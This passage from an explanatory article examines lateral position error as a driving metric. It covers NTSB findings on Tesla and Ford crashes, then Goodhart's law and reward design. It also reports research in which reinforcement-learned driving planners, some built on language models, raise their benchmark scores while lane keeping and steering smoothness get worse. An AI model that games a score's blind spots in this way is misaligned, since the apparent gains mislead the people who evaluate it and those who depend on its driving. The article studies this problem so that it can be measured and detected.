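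The car also sped up after losing the vehicle it had been following. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports, based on the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the car's speed rose from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds before the crash. The cruise control was set to 75 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. The forward collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency brakes did not activate.

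The failure may have been repeatable. The driver had reported that Autopilot steered towards the same area on earlier trips, according to Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature*. Repeated tests at that split might have exposed the problem if they measured offset from the correct lane centre.

### The Fords that stayed in their lanes

In two crashes in 2024 that killed three people in total, the cars stayed in their lanes. Both were Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved highways while the driver watches the road. The NTSB published its final report on the crashes in March 2026.

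One night in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight, with a clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed. The Ford's recorders showed no braking or evasive steering, only small adjustments that kept it in its lane. Investigators found two short tyre marks centred in the lane at the point of impact. The Ford's driving closely matches that of the first policy in the worked example.

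In Philadelphia, another Ford hit a stopped Hyundai at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone. It too stayed in its lane for the last five seconds, without braking or evasive steering. Another car had swerved around the Hyundai shortly before, which gave the Ford's driver less time to see it. The Ford's combined camera and radar system registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact. Its confidence was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5.

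The cars did not slow for the stopped vehicles partly because of a design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs or bridges mistaken for vehicles. Emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars, but the NTSB concluded that it probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Ford's statement that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KTVZ reported, is compatible with that conclusion, because a system that works as designed can still fail to stop for a stationary vehicle.

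Speed made the Philadelphia crash harder to avoid. If nothing blocked the view, the Hyundai would have been visible for about five seconds at 71 mph and almost eight at 45 mph. BlueCruise did not require drivers to use the function that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, and drivers who used it could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that if a car at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would still hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. Braking would greatly reduce the risk of death but wouldn't change the lateral position error.

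### The system's part and the driver's part

In all three crashes, the driver was supposed to supervise the system and did not take over in time. The NTSB assigned different roles to the system and the driver in each case.

| Crash | System's part | Driver's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | Steered into the gore because of its limitations | Did not respond because of distraction, probably by a phone game |
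| San Antonio | Failed to detect and respond to the stopped car | Did not respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia | Allowed excessive speed, including in a work zone | Was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and speeding |

The NTSB included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash. For both Ford crashes, it gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the system's role as a contributing factor. It also concluded that each Ford driver had enough opportunity to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

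The cars' driver monitoring also had weaknesses. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most about one of the last five seconds. The system had warned him twice in the previous half-minute, but a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the camera classified the driver as looking ahead for the full five seconds, although she was probably holding a phone in her line of sight.

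These investigations explain individual crashes but don't give a crash rate. Ford reported 35 incidents involving its partial automation, three of them fatal, to the road-safety regulator NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB considers NHTSA's database incomplete, and calculating a rate would also require the distance driven with the system on. The journalist David Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB announced its findings.

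Accurate lane centring may make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let the driver share the steering more easily. These systems hold the centre less precisely, but their drivers stay more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. A more precise system would therefore score better on lateral position error alone, even though it gives its driver less reason to pay attention. Looser centring helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped either Ford driver, since both were using BlueCruise in hands-free mode.

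## What happens when the score is optimised

Lateral position error is a fairly good guide to lane tracking among policies that weren't trained to reduce it. It can become a worse guide once developers train policies to reduce it or use it to choose between many candidates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

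Selecting the policy with the lowest error can improve the score without improving the driving. Suppose a developer tests 100 policies on ten random routes each. Every policy has a true mean offset of 0.20 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.08 metres between runs. Each ten-run average then has a standard error of about 0.025 metres, so the lowest of the 100 averages will be about 0.14 metres. The policy with that score was just the luckiest, and on fresh routes it would average about 0.20 metres.

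Training on the score can do more damage because it changes how the policies drive. Jahangirova and colleagues found that mean lateral position matched people's ratings of driving, but the networks in their clips had learned by imitation. A network that copies a competent driver tends to stay central and steer smoothly because the driver did both. Training a policy only to reduce its offset does much less to encourage smooth steering.

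### What an offset penalty leaves free

The simplest lane-keeping reward is −|y| at each step, where y is the lateral offset. A car parked in the lane centre gets the highest possible total, zero. The reward can also favour leaving the road if doing so ends the run. At 20 steps a second, a car that drives for a minute with a mean offset of 5 centimetres scores −60. A car that drives off the road after two seconds, with a mean offset of 0.5 metres, scores −20.

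Designers therefore add other terms to the reward. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward of $e^{-1.5d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the lane centre, with a penalty for large steering angles. It also gives a reward of −10 for crashing, leaving the lane or stopping in it.

If the reward has no steering term, an offset penalty does little to discourage fast weaving. A car that weaves 5 centimetres to each side once a second has a mean absolute offset of 3.2 centimetres, so it receives a smaller penalty than a car that holds a steady line 5 centimetres from the centre. But the weaving car's sideways acceleration peaks at 2 metres per second squared and its jerk at 12 metres per second cubed, which would be very uncomfortable.

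An absolute penalty gives the policy more reason to correct tiny errors than a squared one, which may leave the car slightly off centre. With y in metres, moving from 5 centimetres off centre to the exact centre gains 0.05 under −|y| but only 0.0025 under −y². *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) compared the two penalties in a simulated lane change. The absolute penalty produced larger fluctuations in how fast the wheel angle changed, even though the reward also penalised steering.

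In *Learn 2 Rage*, Mares, Podgorski and Reid (2024) describe a similar problem from a 2022 simulated racing competition. The default reward was for progress along the track's centreline and for avoiding the track boundaries. Their agent strongly favoured the centre and swung left and right trying to stay there. They added a penalty for large steering inputs and, because the default reward also hadn't produced fast driving, another for time spent in each section of track. These changes improved the total reward, but no version completed the track without a safety infraction. The team won with a conventional controller that steered using a learned image-processing network.

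Rewarding a central position can still help early in training, when the agent seldom gets far enough to learn from anything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says this reward helps a vehicle learn quickly to stay on track, but warns that combining it with safety rewards can leave the agent stuck in poor habits, such as following slow vehicles indefinitely. The survey repeats the advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". *CaRL* (2025) comes close to following this advice by rewarding only the share of the route completed and reducing that reward while the car breaks rules such as the speed limit.

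In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. They say the same lessons apply to performance metrics.

### When the reward and the test share a measure

Li and Okhrin (2023), in *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained a policy for Duckietown's small robot cars with a reward that includes cross-track error, then tested it with a score that includes lateral deviation. The training reward is −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and otherwise

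$$0.3R_c+0.6R_v+0.1R_\theta,\qquad R_c=0.001^{\,0.6|e|},$$

where e is the cross-track error, $R_v$ concerns speed and $R_\theta$ concerns heading. If e is in metres, $R_c$ falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0.62 when the middle of the car is on the lane line, 11.5 centimetres away.

The test score is

$$T+d-\delta_l-\tfrac12\delta_\phi-\tfrac32 i,$$

where T is the survival time in seconds, d the distance driven in metres, $\delta_l$ and $\delta_\phi$ the lateral and heading deviations added up over time, and i the seconds spent outside the drivable zones. Li and Okhrin stress that this is not the function they trained on. Still, both contain the distance from the intended path, so a low lateral deviation in the test partly confirms that the training worked. It is weaker evidence of good driving in general than it would be for a policy trained without that term.

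The table gives results for one of five simulated tracks. The results for the learned policy and the conventional controller are medians over 100 runs, and the human result is the best of 25 players. All three lasted the full 60 seconds.

| Driver | Distance | Lateral deviation | Time outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, slow | 33.75 m | 1.25 m·s | 0.99 s | 88.50 |
| Learned policy, fast | 62.27 m | 2.56 m·s | 0.38 s | 114.52 |
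| Conventional controller | 33.17 m | 1.69 m·s | 0.25 s | 89.18 |
| Best human | 55.82 m | 3.92 m·s | 1.87 s | 104.01 |

The slow policy deviated less laterally than the conventional controller on four of the five tracks, but on three of those four it spent longer outside the drivable zones. This pattern may not hold, because the slow policy's median time outside was zero on every track in a second evaluation.

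Lateral deviation hardly affects the total score. Switching the learned policy from slow to fast doubles its deviation, which lowers the score by 1.3 points, but the extra distance adds 28.5. The human players knew the formula, and Li and Okhrin acknowledge that this may have encouraged them to take shortcuts and drive fast. On another track, the best human lost 6.5 points for spending 4.3 seconds outside the drivable zones but gained 15 points over the slow policy by driving further.

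### A lane-keeping rule that allows weaving

The most detailed evidence on optimised driving scores comes from NAVSIM, which tests planners, networks that output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. NAVSIM gives the planner a recorded real scene, and a conventional controller then drives a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds.

The original NAVSIM score multiplies penalties for collisions and leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. It has no lane-keeping term. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended score that adds lane keeping, with 2 of the 16 points in the weighted average. Failing it lowers the score by at most an eighth of the maximum. The extended score also excludes most planner failures that the human driver also committed in the same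 scene, so a planner isn't penalised for going around an obstacle as the human did.

A planner fails lane keeping if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the route's centreline for two continuous seconds. The rule excludes junctions because, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains, the centrelines recorded there may be unreliable. In the implementation, a single reading within 0.5 metres resets the count, while readings inside a junction leave it unchanged.

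A car can pass this rule while weaving across almost the whole lane. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 15 metres a second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and its offset in metres after t seconds is

$$y(t)=0.8\sin(2\pi t/6).$$

A car that swings 0.8 metres to each side of the lane centre every six seconds brings its corners within about 4 centimetres of the lines. It still passes, because it stays beyond 0.5 metres for only 1.7 seconds each time, too briefly to fail. A car that holds a steady line 0.51 metres from the centre fails, even though it has the same mean absolute offset and stays at least 34 centimetres from the lines.

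The weaving car would also pass the comfort checks. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics*, which documents a version of the score for the open-source driving system Autoware, gives limits of 4.89 metres per second squared for sideways acceleration and 8.37 metres per second cubed for jerk. The car peaks at 0.9 on both measures. Autoware's version of the lane-keeping rule also exempts signalled lane changes and slow queues, which makes it fairer to normal driving but no stricter about weaving.

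### How a change in driving can leave the score unchanged

Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between closed-loop results for 83 existing planners and a reduced version of the extended score that left out lane keeping. This is good evidence that the score described those planners well, but it doesn't show whether the correlation would hold for planners trained on the score.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how policies drive after training to optimise the score. It identifies three blind spots, where driving can change with little effect on the score: omission, thresholds, and smoothing between the motion a planner requests and the motion the simulator scores.

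For omission and thresholds, the argument uses a derivative. Let D be some aspect of driving, such as the time spent far from the centreline, c the subscore for it, and S the total. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial c}\times\frac{dc}{dD}.$$

A change in driving affects the total by its effect on the subscore multiplied by the subscore's effect on the total. If either effect is zero, the total doesn't change, so training on the total doesn't directly improve that aspect of the planner's driving or keep it from getting worse.

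**Omission** makes the first factor zero. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction, so Zhu and colleagues shifted route-following paths sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. From 37 scenes, they kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths where both avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress, and had identical comfort and time-to-collision scores. The shifted paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against the lane direction, but the mean score differed by only 0.00002.

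The team chose pairs that match on everything the score counts, so the pairs show that the omission exists but not how often planners exploit it. Measuring the offset from the correct lane centre would easily have identified the wrong-way paths.

Thresholds make the second factor zero almost everywhere. Steady offsets of 10 and 40 centimetres both pass the lane-keeping rule, so the rule does not reward a planner for reducing the offset from 40 to 10. The comfort metric has the same problem, because planners failed it in only 0.14% of the team's evaluations. One of its six checks can never fail, because the simulator always records the car's sideways acceleration as zero.

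Thresholds also produce ties. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 chooses from 800 candidate paths, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several candidates shared the highest score. Some of the tied paths were smooth and others zigzagged sharply.

The effects can be small. Plan-R1, a planner tested in a different simulator, had its peak forward jerk rise from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed after reinforcement learning, in traffic that didn't react to the car. Its comfort score hardly changed, but those peaks are still far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13. The car also stayed on the road more often.

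The simulator scores the motion the controller produces, which is smoother than the plan because the controller can't follow every kink in the requested path. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive v2's plans, they removed 70% to 74% of the zigzag, but the mean score changed by less than 0.01.

Lateral offset has a similar weakness, because it can stay near zero while the steering shakes. In the bicycle model, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 20 metres a second moves less than a millimetre to either side if the policy switches the front wheels between 1 degree left and 1 degree right every twentieth of a second.

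### Lane keeping after training on another score

Zhu and colleagues then compared published planners before and after optimisation. Most first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the original NAVSIM score. GTRS-Dense instead learned from the scores of candidate paths, while TOAD searches for a higher-scoring path during driving, without changing the network.

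In the table, lane keeping is the share of scenes that passed the rule. To measure heading jitter, the team calculated how much each path turned from one half-second segment to the next, then added up the changes in that turn, so a steady bend gives zero and a zigzag gives a high value.

| Planner | Original score | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
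| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The score rose in all seven comparisons, but lane keeping got worse in six of them. TOAD's gain in score could be due to chance. For ReCogDrive-2B, the share of scenes that failed lane keeping rose from 14.0% to 19.8%, or about 700 more scenes out of 12,146. Its jitter, measured in radians over six changes of turn, also increased, with the average change rising from about 5 degrees to about 16.

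NoRD is the exception, since its score, lane keeping and jitter all improved. It started from a much lower score, which left more room for improvement, and it can only choose from a fixed set of paths based on human driving. That restriction might have prevented strange paths, but Zhu and colleagues didn't remove it to test this.

The planners were trained on composite scores that omitted lane keeping, so the results show that driving can get worse in ways such a score doesn't count. A policy trained only on lateral error could likewise get worse on jerk, speed or distance to other cars, but these results don't include such a policy, and measuring the size of the effect would take a different experiment.

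The lower lane-keeping figures don't prove that the planners became more dangerous. A car may leave the centreline for a good reason, and the original score does penalise collisions and leaving the road. In artificial scenes where the car started away from the human driver's path, lane keeping rose slightly for both ReCogDrive planners and for Qwen-Drive.

The lane-keeping rule detected a change in driving that the score had missed, partly because the rule wasn't part of the optimisation target. Adding it to the score helps only a little, because ReCogDrive-2B's extended score still rises from 0.834 to 0.854. Training on that score would reward planners for passing the rule, but they could pass by weaving, so a pass would be weaker evidence of good lane tracking.

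TOAD suggests that adding a missing measure to the score can keep that measure from getting worse during optimisation. When it searched for the highest predicted original score in difficult scenes, the direction score of its top candidate fell from 0.94 to 0.91 in one round. A version that searched on the extended score, which includes direction, showed no such fall. The two versions also used different networks and weights, so the added term may not explain the whole difference.

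### Gains that reversed when the car followed the plan exactly

In the tests above, each planner made one plan per scene. Zhu and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in which five planners made a new plan every half-second for four seconds. They used 288 difficult scenes and executed the plans in two ways. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the path, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to each planned position.

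| Planner | Score with controller | Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Optimisation improved every planner when a controller drove the car, but with playback it made three of the five much worse. For Qwen-Drive, the number of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. The first plan in each scene was identical under both methods, so the difference came from execution and the replanning that followed.

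Qwen-Drive's failures developed as it repeatedly revised its planned speed upwards. After reinforcement learning, 83% of its plans in an earlier set of playback runs predicted that the car would slow down, but each new plan tended to replace that slowdown with a higher speed. In the main comparison, these revisions averaged 2.2 metres a second under playback and 0.6 with the controller. In one playback run, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 metres a second within four seconds and left the road at a junction. When the car had to follow its first plan without replanning, switching between playback and the controller made almost no difference to the score, so a test of single plans would have missed the problem.

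Playback is less realistic in one way, because no real car can follow a plan exactly. But a real car's controller and tyres also differ from the simulated ones, and the reversals show that a gain can depend heavily on such details. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the planners learned to exploit the controller's smoothing, because they didn't isolate which part of the motion the smoothing removed. They also didn't test the planners on real roads or run this comparison with traffic that reacts to the car.
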